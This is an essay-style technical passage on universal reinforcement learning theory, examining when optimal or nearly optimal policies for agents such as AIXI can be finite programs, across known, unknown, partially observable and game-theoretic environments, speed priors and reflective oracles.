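$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde V_{51}(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde V_{51}(\pi^*) \ge V_{51}(\pi^*) - 0.0032 \ge V(\pi^*) - 0.0078$$

The first inequality holds because the estimates are never too high and later rewards are never negative. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy according to the estimates. The third subtracts the largest possible error in the estimates, and the fourth subtracts the most that AIXI could earn after step 51. The loss is below 0.01, as required.

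Besides the 57 bits, the program needs about 12 bits for the number 51, in Legg's encoding, and code for running the reference machine, applying the discount and planning. The length of that code doesn't grow with the horizon. Each further step adds about one bit to the stored total but doubles the size of the table.

The short program may have to wait extremely long before its first action, whereas a program with the full table can look up its next action at once. No computable formula gives an upper limit on this wait for every horizon and precision. If one did, a program could refine its estimates for that long, and they would be guaranteed to reach the required precision without any stored information.

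This is also why no general method can find the stored bits. Such a method would make the mixture estimable, and it is known not to be. For one particular machine, someone might settle a few of the bits by proving that certain programs will never produce more output, but that isn't a general method. Guessing the bits is risky, because the program acts on poor estimates if the stored number is too low and waits forever if it is too high.

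### Seven bits instead of fifty-seven

The program can be even shorter because it only has to identify a good policy when it finds one, which doesn't require information about how accurate its estimates are.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that a program can approximate the best possible value in the universal mixture from below, provided that rewards are never negative. Suppose the best value is 0.6237 and a program stores it rounded down to 0.62. The program then lists all finite tables, of every length, and raises its lower bounds on their values in parallel. When one table's lower bound exceeds 0.62, the program stops searching and follows that table.

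Finite tables come arbitrarily close to the best value, so at least one has a value above 0.62 and the search always ends. The table it finds is less than 0.01 below the best, because the stored number is at most 0.01 below it. If the best value is a multiple of 0.01, the program has to store the next multiple down. The stored number is one of a hundred, from 0.00 to 0.99, so it fits in seven bits, however many percepts there are. The program no longer needs to include the horizon.

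So one can write a hundred programs, identical except for the stored number, and be certain that at least one is within 0.01 of AIXI. The programs whose number is below the best value will eventually act, and the others will search forever. The right program is the one with the highest number among those that eventually act. But if the program storing 0.63 has not acted after a billion years, there is no general way to tell whether it will ever find a table.

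The finite policy exists, is modest in length, and would run on an ordinary computer with enough memory and time if someone supplied it by luck. Finding it deliberately requires a few bits of information we lack about which programs eventually produce output. Orseau and Ring's remark therefore has a fairly narrow meaning in the standard setting. Not knowing the environment can make the exactly optimal policy infinitely long, but a very short policy can come within 1% of the reward scale of the optimum.

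### Nearly best at the start, or after every history

These programs are nearly best when judged before the first step, but they may do badly later. The table for a discount of 0.9 runs out after step 44, and from then on the agent repeats one action whatever happens. It may earn nothing when it could be earning 1 at every step. The table was still a good choice at the start, because all rewards after step 44 together counted for less than 0.01.

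One can work out how quickly the guarantee weakens. Suppose a policy is within ε of the best at the start. Compare it with an agent that follows the same policy for $n$ steps and then switches to the best one. The switch can't gain more than ε, since no agent exceeds the best value. The gain is the average shortfall after $n$ steps, multiplied by the share of discount weight still left. The average shortfall is therefore at most

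$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma_{n+1}}$$

With a discount of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, this bound is 0.029 after 10 steps and 0.082 after 20. After 44 steps it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Even before then, it limits only the average shortfall over the histories that can occur under the policy, and the shortfall after an unlikely history can be much larger.

A longer table postpones the problem. An agent can stay within 0.01 of the best after every history in the first 1,000 steps by copying AIXI for 1,044 steps, which leaves at least 44 steps to copy after any of those histories. The table must also list past actions to cover histories that the agent's own policy would never produce, but it is still finite. If step $t$ has weight $1/(t(t+1))$, the agent has to look further ahead over time, and after 1,000 steps it needs about 99,000 more.

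For any given period, therefore, some finite policy is nearly best. But there may be no single finite program that stays nearly best forever, since for some reference machines such a program would have to solve the halting problem. Orseau and Ring's equation ranks initial programs by their value at the start, so for their purpose a program only needs to be nearly best then. A designer who wants an agent that still behaves sensibly after a million steps should probably choose a discount that gives those later steps more weight, and accept a longer table.

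### What the argument needs

Genewein and colleagues point out that endless tasks have no uniquely right way to trade off near rewards against distant ones, so the choice of discount is partly arbitrary. But the argument doesn't depend on a particular discount, or even on rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces the sum of discounted rewards with any continuous utility function, where continuity roughly means that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. Since there are finitely many actions and percepts, continuity implies that for any ε there is a number of steps $k$, the same for every history, after which no continuation can change the utility by more than ε. Copying a policy for $k$ steps then gives nearly the same expected utility, as in the lemma.

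Legg and Hutter's original measure has no explicit discount, only a limit of 1 on total reward. The lemma fails here because, for any $k$, an environment can give all its reward at step $k+1$. But for any one policy, the expected reward after step $k$, averaged over all the environments, shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so a long enough table still comes within ε of the policy's score. This result is weaker than the lemma because there is no simple formula for how long the table has to be.

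A nearly optimal policy can exist even when no optimal policy does. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the reward grows while the agent waits to collect it. Without discounting, no policy is optimal, but a short program that collects at step 100 gets a reward of more than 0.99.

The argument fails if only the long-run average reward counts. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever and records the results, and an agent has to guess the recorded bits in order, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. A policy that contains the whole infinite record is always right, so it averages 1. Any particular finite program will almost certainly average 1/2, and because programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, all of them average 1/2 on almost every record. Under a discount of 0.9, by contrast, a program that stores the first 44 bits has a value above 0.99.

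The theorem also assumes that the agent affects the world only through its actions. In Orseau and Ring's embedded model, the first program is itself part of the world, so two programs that agree on their first $k$ bits need not be nearly equal in value. For example, if utility is 1 when the first program contains infinitely many live cells and 0 otherwise, every finite start has value 0, even though some infinite starts have value 1. In the earlier examples, large enough finite starts came arbitrarily close to the best value. Some finite first program always comes within ε of the least upper bound on the values of finite programs, by definition. No infinite policy can exceed that bound in the standard setting, but whether an infinite program can exceed it in the embedded model depends on the environment and the utility function.

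## When the environment is known: optimal policies can still be infinite

A designer who knows an environment's exact rules may still have no finite optimum. Orseau and Ring's reason for a length limit, that the designer knows nothing yet about the environment, therefore doesn't fully explain the need for one. The world that rewards live cells is an example, but a rather artificial one, because its utility function rewards length itself. When agent and environment are separate, a longer program gets no reward just for being longer. Some known environments then have very short optimal policies, while others have no optimal policy that a program can follow.

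### States the agent can see

In the easiest case, the environment has finitely many states and the agent always sees the current one. The state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. This is usually called a Markov decision process.

Suppose there are ten states and four actions. Once the agent knows the current state, the rest of the history doesn't affect what happens next. Under geometric discounting, the relative weights of future rewards are also the same at every step. So an action that is best in a state at one time is best there at any time, and a table listing one action per state is enough for an optimal policy. Each action takes two bits to specify, so the table takes 20 bits. At least one of the $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible tables is optimal, no matter how random the environment is.

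A computer can also find the table in polynomial time, according to a result Leike and Hutter cite, so the work grows only moderately with the number of states. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, the best action may depend on the time as well as the state, because an action that only brings reward later is useless at the last step. The table then needs an entry for each state at each step, but it is still finite.

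### States the agent can't see

Now suppose the agent gets only clues about the state. The environment has two coins, one that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and one that gives 1 with probability 0.3. It picks one at the start, with equal probability, and tosses it forever while the agent guesses the next bit. The designer knows these rules, and only the choice of coin is hidden. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has hidden states and known probabilities.

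The history matters again, but it can be summarised by a belief, which gives each hidden state a probability based on everything the agent has seen and done. *Restricted Value Iteration* (2011) states the standard result that under discounting, some optimal policy depends only on the current belief. In the game with two coins, the belief is a single number, the probability that the coin is the one favouring 1, and it can take infinitely many values. It starts at 0.5 and is 0.7 when 1s are ahead by one, 0.845 when ahead by two and 0.927 when ahead by three.

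The best guess is 1 if the belief is above one half and 0 if it is below, which is the same as guessing the more common bit so far. No finite memory is enough for this rule, by the argument about leads of 3 and 5. So even a fully known environment with two hidden states can require unlimited memory for exact optimality. A small memory does almost as well, though. An agent whose counter stops at 10 in either direction has 21 memory states, which fit in five bits, and its long-run average reward is within 0.0001 of the best possible 0.7. The exact rule can still be written as a 36-character program.

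An infinite number of beliefs doesn't always require infinite memory. Suppose the environment switches coins with probability 0.25 after each toss. If the belief is $p$ before a toss that comes up 1, then before the next toss it is

$$0.25 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{0.7p}{0.7p + 0.3(1-p)}$$

A run of 1s raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.639, 0.653 and so on towards a limit of about 0.659. The belief can again take infinitely many values, but a single 0 brings even a belief of 0.659 down to 0.477. The best guess is therefore always the last bit, which is all the agent has to remember. If the environment switched coins less than about 21% of the time, one 0 would not always change the best guess, and the agent would need more memory.

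For a fixed number of steps, the agent has finitely many plans, each specifying what to do after every possible series of observations. With two hidden states, the value of a plan is an average of its values in the two states, weighted by the agent's belief, so its graph against the belief is a straight line. The best achievable value at each belief is the height of the highest line there, so the graph of the best value has finitely many straight pieces. Kaelbling et al. (1998) point out that over an infinite horizon this graph may have infinitely many pieces, although a long enough finite horizon approximates it arbitrarily closely.

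A controller with finite memory contributes one line for each of its memory states. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013) describes how the standard method, which computes the best values for longer and longer horizons, sometimes reaches an optimal graph with finitely many pieces. That graph is equivalent to a finite controller that cycles through its memory states, but the method doesn't reliably reach one.

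### The cost of too little memory

In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) ask how much value an agent must lose if it has only $B$ bits of memory. If the unavoidable loss is zero, finite memory is enough. They derive a general lower bound on this loss from situations in which different beliefs require different actions. The bound is high if the agent often gets into such situations, if a wrong action there loses a lot of value, and if $B$ bits are too few to tell the beliefs apart.

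In one of their examples, the exact loss is known. An object moves randomly around a ring of $K$ positions, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it names the current position. It sees where the object starts. At each later step, a sensor shows the position with probability $q$ and otherwise shows only how far the object has just moved. An agent that remembers the last position can add the movement to it and is always right. With $B$ bits, where $2^B$ divides $K$, the smallest possible loss is

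$$\gamma(1-q)\left(1 - \frac{2^B}{K}\right)$$

on a scale where the best value is 1. For 16 positions, a discount of 0.9 and a $q$ of 0.2, an agent with no memory loses 0.675. With one bit it loses 0.63, with two 0.54 and with three 0.36. A fourth bit removes the loss completely, so it is worth more than the first three together.

This limits the controller's memory, not the length of its program. Kutay and colleagues allow a different rule at every step, so even a controller with no memory could follow an infinite list of actions. A limit on program length would exclude most such lists.

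No program can determine, for every infinite-horizon POMDP and every target, whether some policy has a value above the target. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this for discounted, undiscounted and average rewards in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, settling a question open since 1987.

With discounting, the only difficulty is testing for exact equality, as with AIXI's ties. A program can calculate the best value ever more precisely by planning further ahead, but it can never confirm that the value equals the target. Without discounting, Madani and colleagues show that even approximate versions of the problem can be undecidable. Their theorem rules out a single method that works for all POMDPs, but it doesn't imply that any particular POMDP has an optimal policy that no program can compute.

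Restricting memory can make such questions answerable. In *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, Chatterjee and Chmelík consider whether any controller can achieve the highest possible long-run average reward with probability 1. A program can decide whether any finite-memory controller does this, though the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the POMDP, but no program can decide it for controllers with unlimited memory. If finite memory were always enough, the two questions would have the same answers and both would be decidable, so in some POMDPs only a controller with infinite memory succeeds.

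### Opponents that are programs

An environment can also contain an opponent that runs a program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

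Suppose the players repeat the game forever, and one of them plays tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy has two states, and an opponent who knows the strategy always knows which state it is in. Finding the best response is therefore the easy problem with visible states, and the solution is a table with two entries. If each round counts for more than a third as much as the one before, the best response is to cooperate every time.

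The same is true of every strategy that a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, can play. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996), Nachbar and Zame noted that some automaton always plays a best response to such a strategy. There may be no single automaton that can find a best response to every automaton, but a Turing machine can. One might therefore hope that Turing machines are a better standard of bounded rationality and that nothing more powerful is needed.

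Nachbar and Zame proved that in some games, including the discounted repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Turing machine can play a strategy to which a best response exists, but no Turing machine can play a best response. Even a player who knows such an opponent's entire program therefore has no optimal program to use against it.

### A game of naming bits

A game with a single agent shows how this can happen. Number all programs that take a number as input 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step $n$, the agent names a bit. From then on, the environment runs program $n$ on the input $n$, doing one more computing step of it at each time step. If the program halts and outputs the bit that the agent named, the agent has made a mistake, and the environment withholds one reward. Otherwise the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step. (If several mistakes come to light at once, the environment withholds the next few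 rewards one after another.)

The environment is deterministic, and its rules fit into a short program. If program $n$ outputs 0, the right bit is 1, and if it outputs 1, the right bit is 0. If it outputs anything else or never halts, both bits are right. There is always at least one right bit, so there is a policy that always names one. That policy never loses a reward, so its value is 1, the highest possible.

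No program can follow such a policy. For any agent that is a program, there is a second program that takes a number $n$, simulates the agent and the game for $n$ steps, and outputs the bit the agent names at step $n$. Suppose this second program is number 5,000. Then at step 5,000, the agent names the same bit that program 5,000 outputs on input 5,000. The environment eventually detects the match and withholds a reward.

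Adding useless lines to the second program gives infinitely many programs with the same output but different numbers, so the agent makes infinitely many mistakes. Every finite program therefore has a value below 1, while an infinitely long program could store a correct bit for every step and have a value of 1. The optimal program is infinitely long even though the designer knows the environment completely.

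### Why a nearly faultless program exists

With a discount of 0.9, a program that stores the first 44 correct bits would again be nearly optimal, but the designer would have to know those bits. A simpler program doesn't need them, because a mistake doesn't reduce the reward until the environment detects it.

Before naming a bit at step $n$, this program runs program $n$ on the input $n$ for 44 computing steps. If program $n$ halts in that time with an output of 0 or 1, the agent names the other bit. Otherwise it names 0. It can then be wrong only about a program that takes more than 44 computing steps to halt, and the environment needs at least as long to detect the mistake. By then, less than 1% of the discount weight is left. This is true at every step, and the agent can do nothing about earlier mistakes, so the program stays within 0.01 of the best possible value after every history. With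 a discount of 0.99, it would need to run each program for 459 computing steps.

Leike and Hutter show that something similar is possible in every known computable environment, assuming that the environment never stops producing percepts and that the discount is computable. For any ε above zero, an agent can look ahead until the remaining discount weight is too small to matter, estimate the value of each action up to that point with a small enough error, and take the action with the highest estimate. An ordinary program can do this, and it is ε-optimal after every history.

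For exact optimality, they prove only that some optimal policy is limit-computable, again because of ties. In the game of naming bits, the two bits are tied if program $n$ never halts, but the agent can't distinguish this case from one in which the program hasn't halted yet. In a known computable environment with no ties, a program could refine its estimates until one action was clearly best, so the optimal policy would be finite.

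An exact optimal policy can be infinite even when the environment is known, but not knowing the environment can make it impossible to find even a nearly optimal one. A designer who has a program for the environment can write a nearly optimal agent straight away. Under the universal mixture, no general method can find a program that is nearly optimal from the start.

### Which games have such opponents

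The existence of these nearly optimal programs depends on discounting. If only the long-run average counts, late mistakes count as much as early ones, and programs can fall far short of the best strategy. Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time opponent for the repeated prisoner's dilemma against which every program averages at most 2.5, while some strategy that no program can play averages 4.

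The opponent divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the one before. Each phase is assigned a program, an earlier round and a number of computing steps. If the program would have taken exactly that many steps to produce the move the player made in that round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates. A player that is a program faces infinitely many phases of defection. It can earn at most 1 per round in such a phase, which is about as long as all the earlier rounds together. Even if the player had earned 4 in every earlier round, its average would fall to about 2.5 by the end of the phase. A player that could tell what every program would do could avoid these phases by always making the other move in the rounds the opponent checks.

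In rock-paper-scissors, every computable opponent that has a best response has a computable one. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) identifies the games in which some computable opponent has a best response but no computable one, when the player's score is the long-run average payoff. The test uses the player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest value, over the opponent's actions in a single round, of the most the player can get against that action. If the player has at least two actions, such an opponent exists exactly when the player could get more than the minmax payoff in a round. Checking this takes one pass through the table of payoffs.

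In rock-paper-scissors, every move can be beaten, so the minmax payoff is a win, the highest payoff. A player who knows the opponent's program can simulate it before each round and win every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player can earn 4 if the opponent cooperates but at most 1 if the opponent defects, so the opponent can reward some behaviour and punish the rest.

In one of their constructions, the opponent tests the player in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In round $2^t$, the right move depends on what program $t$ outputs when given its own number as input. The opponent keeps running these programs, and if it finds that the player failed a test, it holds the player to the minmax payoff forever. The tests are so rare that they don't affect the long-run average payoff of a player who passes them all. No program can pass them all, for much the same reason that none can play the game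 of naming bits without a mistake.

In many games, an opponent that behaves like this may be doing as well as it can for itself. Dargaj and Simonsen also consider Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A player with at least two actions can face such an opponent in equilibrium exactly when some equilibrium of the repeated game gives that player more than the minmax payoff. This is possible in their version of the stag hunt, where the minmax payoff is 1 and two hunters earn 3 each by hunting a stag together. In a game called Deadlock, such opponents exist because the player can earn more than the minmax payoff of 2, but they are never part of an equilibrium because no equilibrium gives the player more than 2.

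Nachbar and Zame's opponents for discounted games are also in equilibrium, and their strategies meet the stricter condition of remaining an equilibrium after any course of play. When Dargaj and Simonsen wrote, there were known sufficient conditions for a discounted game to have such opponents, but no complete list of the games that do.

### When waiting is always better

Some computable opponents have no best response at all. With long-run averages, these exist whenever the player could earn more than the minmax payoff, and Dargaj and Simonsen's example is easy to play through. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent defects until the player defects for the first time, in round $t$. After that, it defects in every round whose number is a multiple of $t+1$ and cooperates in the others. A player who defects from round $t$ onwards averages

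$$\frac{4t + 1}{t + 1}$$

which is 2.5 for $t = 1$, 3.7 for $t = 9$ and 3.97 for $t = 99$. It is always better to wait one more round before defecting, but a player who cooperates forever gets nothing.

Chance can have the same effect in a very small environment. Fortnow and Whang describe a game of matching pennies in which the player gets 1 for showing the same side as the opponent and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent is an automaton with a handful of states whose next state is sometimes random. A player who shows tails for $k$ rounds and heads from then on has an expected long-run average of $1 - 2^{-k}$. Each extra round of tails halves the risk of ending up with an average of 0, but a player who shows tails forever averages −1, so no strategy, computable or not, is optimal.

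*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses an example much like Lattimore and Hutter's growing reward to explain why its utility functions must be continuous. The first time the agent takes action 1, at step $t$, it gets a reward of $1 - 1/t$, and all its other rewards are 0. Without discounting, waiting one more step is again always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0.

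After a million steps of waiting, the agent's final utility could still be either 0 or a value just below 1. The gap between these possibilities doesn't shrink however long the agent waits, so the utility function is discontinuous, and the usual proof that an optimal policy exists fails. Policies that take action 1 later and later approach the policy of never taking it. Their values rise towards 1, but the value of never taking action 1 is 0. Values can't jump like this with a continuous utility function, such as a discounted sum of rewards, which is why the game of naming bits has an optimal policy and this one doesn't.

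An infinitely long program would not help in this environment, since every policy either acts at some step or never does. With a length limit, the best policy would be the program that waits longest among those of at most $l$ bits that eventually take action 1. No algorithm can find this program for every $l$, because we could use its waiting time to determine which slightly shorter programs halt.

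## When the environment is unknown but restricted: assumptions that make the optimum finite

The best policy can be finite even when the agent doesn't know its environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments, one that gives a reward of 1 for action 0 and nothing for action 1, and another that does the reverse. The best policy is to try either action, keep it if it brings a reward, and otherwise switch to the other for good. An agent can follow this policy with two memory states, one for each action. With a discount of 0.9, the policy's value is 0.95, because the first step carries a tenth of the total weight and the agent has a one-half chance of choosing the wrong action on that step. An agent that knew its environment would get 1 and would need only one memory state.

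A mixture of candidate environments behaves like a single environment. If a program can compute the mixture to any precision, a designer who has that program is in the same position as one who knows the environment. Some program is then nearly best after every history, and only exact ties can prevent a program from being optimal. The number of candidates therefore matters less than whether a program can compute their mixture.

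### Unknown slot machines

Suppose an agent can play either of two slot machines at each step. The old one pays 1 with probability 0.6. The new one pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and the agent considers every value equally likely. The first play of the new machine is worth only 0.5 on average. With a discount of 0.9, the new machine is still the better choice, because the agent can stay with it if it does well and leave if it doesn't.

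In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that, under geometric discounting, an agent can assess each machine separately in problems like this. A machine's Gittins index is the sure payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and playing the machine with the option of switching to the payment later. The best policy always plays the machine with the highest index. The old machine's index is 0.6. The new one's is about 0.70 at first, rises to 0.80 after a win and falls to 0.50 after a loss. An agent that loses its first play therefore switches permanently to the old machine, since it learns nothing more about the new one.

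The rule is short, but no finite memory is enough to follow it. After 30 wins in a row, the agent keeps playing the new machine through at least 19 straight losses, because its estimate of the chance of winning is still above 0.6. After 300 wins, it keeps playing through at least 199. The number of losses it should tolerate has no upper limit, so it needs infinitely many memory states. As with the more common bit, the memory needed grows slowly, and two counts of up to a million take about 40 bits.

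Ties are a minor complication. A program may be unable to confirm that two machines with different records have exactly equal indices, but it can stop comparing them at the twentieth decimal place with negligible loss.

### A finite list of candidates

The two-action example extends to any finite list of deterministic environments that each have finitely many states. After any history, each environment on the list either fits everything the agent has seen or is ruled out, and the relative weights of those that fit have not changed. So the agent only has to remember which environments still fit and what state each would now be in. With three environments of ten states each, there are at most $7 \times 10^3 = 7{,}000$ combinations, and a table listing the best action for each is exactly optimal.

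A short list of possible environments does not guarantee a finite optimal policy if the environments are complicated. The game of naming bits has no optimal program even when it is the only environment on the list. If the list is finite and every environment on it is computable, nearly optimal policies are certain to have programs, but an exactly optimal policy may not. If the environments involve chance, the exactly optimal policy may need unlimited memory even when each environment has a single state, as with the coins that favour 1 and 0.

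The designer may not have weights for the candidate environments. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) studies agents that don't need them. The optimistic agent picks the environment on its list in which it could achieve the highest value, follows the best policy for that environment, and picks again when an observation contradicts its choice. If the true environment is on a finite list of deterministic ones, the agent acts optimally from some step onwards. It may never identify the true environment, because if no observation contradicts a wrong choice, the agent still gets the value it expected.

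The agent can fall short of the best value by more than ε at no more than

$$(m-1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, where $m$ is the number of environments on the list and values lie between 0 and 1. For ten environments, a discount of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, this is 414 steps. If the chosen environment predicts the next 44 steps correctly, the agent receives nearly all of the promised value, and the true environment can't offer more because it was on the list too. Serious losses therefore occur only in the 44 or so steps before a contradiction, and there can be at most nine contradictions. The bound gives no indication of when they will happen.

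Sunehag and Hutter improve the bound for environments built from separate laws. Twenty lamps that are each permanently on or off make 1,048,576 possible environments, but only 40 laws, such as "lamp 7 is on". Each contradiction removes a law and every environment that uses it, so the bound falls from about 48 million steps to 921.

Eventual optimality and the best average reward can require different finite policies. In one of Sunehag and Hutter's examples, an agent starts at the left end of a row of six positions, where its reward is 0 per step. The next four positions each give −1 per step, and the last gives either 1 or −1. With a discount of 0.9, walking to the end earns a total of 3.1 in the good case and −6.1 in the bad case, including the walk back. If the two cases have equal weight, the best policy on average is to stay put, but the optimistic agent walks to the end. Optimism can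 also be disastrous if mistakes are permanent. Sunehag and Hutter suggest first removing any action that leads to disaster in some environment on the list, but in Hutter's example of the two doors this would remove both.

When environments are stochastic, observations rarely rule one out with certainty. The agent therefore drops an environment once the history's probability under that environment falls below a fraction $z$ of its highest probability under any environment. With probability at least $1 - z(m-1)$, the agent keeps the true environment and eventually stays within any given ε of the best value.

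In the two-coin example with $z = 0.001$, the agent drops a coin once the bit that coin makes less likely leads by nine. Both coins allow an average reward of 0.7, so the agent can guess 1 until it drops the coin favouring 1, and guess 0 forever if that happens. This takes 19 memory states, 17 for the leads from −8 to 8 and two for the final decisions. The chance of settling on the wrong guess is about 0.0005, and the exact optimum needs unlimited memory to avoid this risk.

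### Infinite lists

The set of candidate environments can be infinite, as long as a program can list them, compute each one and compute its weight. Suppose the $n$-th environment has weight $2^{-n}$. The environments after the seventh have a combined weight of 0.0078, so the first seven determine every policy's value at the start to within 0.01. The agent needs more of them later, because an environment far down the list may have given the agent's history a much higher probability than the others did. After a history that had a probability of one in a million, it needs the first 27. The number needed is always finite and computable, so the designer can write a program that stays nearly best after every history. Whether a program can be exactly optimal again depends on ties.

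Some infinite classes of environments can be replaced by finite ones. With a discount of 0.9, changing a slot machine's chance of paying by 0.0005 changes the value of any policy by at most 0.005. A thousand evenly spaced chances therefore represent the unknown machine well enough for most purposes. Sunehag and Hutter use this kind of approximation to extend their results to classes that finitely many environments can cover to any given accuracy.

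However, no such list can contain every computable environment, by another diagonal argument. Given any list of computable bit streams, a program can output at step $n$ whichever bit has the lower estimated probability under the $n$-th stream, which produces a computable stream that is not on the list. To include every computable environment, a designer has to allow programs that may get stuck, as the universal mixture does, and the mixture is then no longer computable.

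### Penalising slow programs

Setting a fixed time limit is one way to choose which environments to leave out, but any fixed limit is arbitrary. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) avoids it by giving less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it along with a variant of their own. If a program $p$ has $|p|$ bits and takes $t$ steps to print the data, it contributes

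$$\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t} \quad\text{(Schmidhuber, roughly)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t} \quad\text{(the variant)}$$

In the variant, halving the running time offsets one extra bit of length. A 15-bit program that takes 10 steps gets about three times the weight of a 10-bit program that takes 1,000. Under Schmidhuber's prior, length counts for more, and the 10-bit program gets roughly ten times the weight of the 15-bit one.

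Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable because a short program may print the data after any amount of time and add a lot of weight. Under a speed prior, a program that takes that long adds little weight. Schmidhuber's definition runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, each program of $n \le i$ bits gets $2^{i-n}$ steps, and all phases after the $k$-th together contribute at most $2^{-k}$. The first ten phases take 18,434 steps and leave out at most 0.001 of weight. The first twenty take about 40 million steps and leave out at most 0.000001.

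The calculation soon becomes impractical, because a long history has a very low probability and the program has to make the error much smaller than that. Filan and colleagues show that approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the data, and approximating their variant takes doubly exponential time. Neither can be approximated in polynomial time to any fixed relative accuracy on all data. If the variant could be, a program could generate a stream in polynomial time by always printing the bit to which the approximation gave a lower probability. But predictions based on the variant make only logarithmically many errors on any deterministic stream that a program can generate in polynomial time, so they can't be wrong at every step.

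Filan and colleagues consider only prediction, but the same cut-off works for programs that compute percepts from actions. A designer could therefore write down a program that is nearly best under a speed prior, which no general method can provide under the universal mixture. This requires assuming that slow environments are unlikely, which may be false. A speed prior also doesn't exclude ties. The game of naming bits can get a substantial weight because it runs quickly, doing only one more step of each program at a time.

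### If the world is finite

Hibbard thinks these difficulties are unnecessary because the world is finite. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2002 that the observable universe can hold at most $10^{120}$ bits. Hibbard argues that well-confirmed physics therefore justifies a finite limit, and proposes that agents model their environments with finite stochastic loop programs instead of Turing machines. Such a model always finishes its calculation, so a mixture of finitely many of them is computable.

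If the agent could see the whole state of such a world, a finite table would be exactly optimal. But $10^{120}$ bits allow $2^{10^{120}}$ states, and a table with a row for each state would be too large to store in that world. Even a world of 100 bits would need a table with about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ rows.

A program need not contain the table of best actions, so the table's size is a weaker objection than it seems. If the world's rules are short, the program can store them with a general method for solving Markov decision processes and compute the best action itself. Its length then doesn't depend on the number of states, but the computation would need an impossible amount of time and memory.

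Real agents don't see the whole state, and hidden states can make unlimited memory necessary even in a finite world. But an agent inside the world can't have unlimited memory. If nothing in the world can exceed $10^{120}$ bits, there are finitely many possible first programs and one of them is best. This physical bound has the same effect as Orseau and Ring's length limit, with $l$ equal to $10^{120}$. It only helps a designer who is certain of that bound, since a world of unknown size may have no finite optimum.

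*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) defends infinite idealisations on similar grounds. Turing machines have infinite tapes, although a finite universe could contain only finitely many machines. Without such simplifications, computer science would be full of arbitrary decisions about how much memory a computer has and how long it can run before the universe ends. People know little about these limits and change their minds about them quickly. This argument seems right for general theory, and it doesn't conflict with Hibbard's aim of specifying an agent that a computer could run. A finite limit makes the agent's definition computable but doesn't bring the agent much closer to being practical.

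### Environments that contain equally capable agents

The restrictions so far leave environments out of the class. The opposite approach is to enlarge the class until it contains agents like the one being designed. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who act optimally on their beliefs in a repeated game eventually play nearly as they would in an equilibrium, provided each gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. This condition, which they called a grain of truth, is hard to meet because the best response to a class of strategies tends to fall outside that class. AIXI, for instance, is not in the class of environments it considers.

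Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, solve this problem. Such an oracle answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 on a given input is above or below some number $p$. The program can toss coins and consult the same oracle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains how the oracle handles a program that queries it about itself and then outputs whichever bit the oracle reports as less likely. The oracle gives each answer with equal probability, so the program outputs each bit with probability exactly 1/2 and neither answer is wrong. The oracle has to be right only when the probability differs from $p$. If a program might never output anything, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either bit.

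The same freedom removes the problem of ties. Suppose an agent wants to compare actions A and B, with values $V_A$ and $V_B$. It describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(V_A - V_B + 1)$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, and the oracle's answer leads the agent to choose A. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but then both actions are optimal. The agent gets a usable answer without having to confirm the tie. So for every environment that programs can compute with the oracle, some finite program with access to the oracle is exactly optimal. This includes the mixture of all such environments, so the best policy for the class belongs to the class.

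"Finite program" now means a finite text that can look up answers in an infinite table. The thesis shows that one such table is limit-computable. A search starts with the first question and adds another at each stage, using more precise answers and longer running times. It backtracks whenever the answers so far have no consistent extension. Each stage has only finitely many options, so each answer eventually settles. The exactly optimal policy is therefore limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is better than anyone has shown for AIXI without allowing an error of ε.

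No ordinary program computes this policy, because the class contains every computable environment and Leike and Hutter's argument about AIXI also applies here. A program's length also means little unless one fixes the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. Even the halting policy would then have a finite program, because the oracle can answer freely about programs that never produce an output, and those answers could encode the right guesses.

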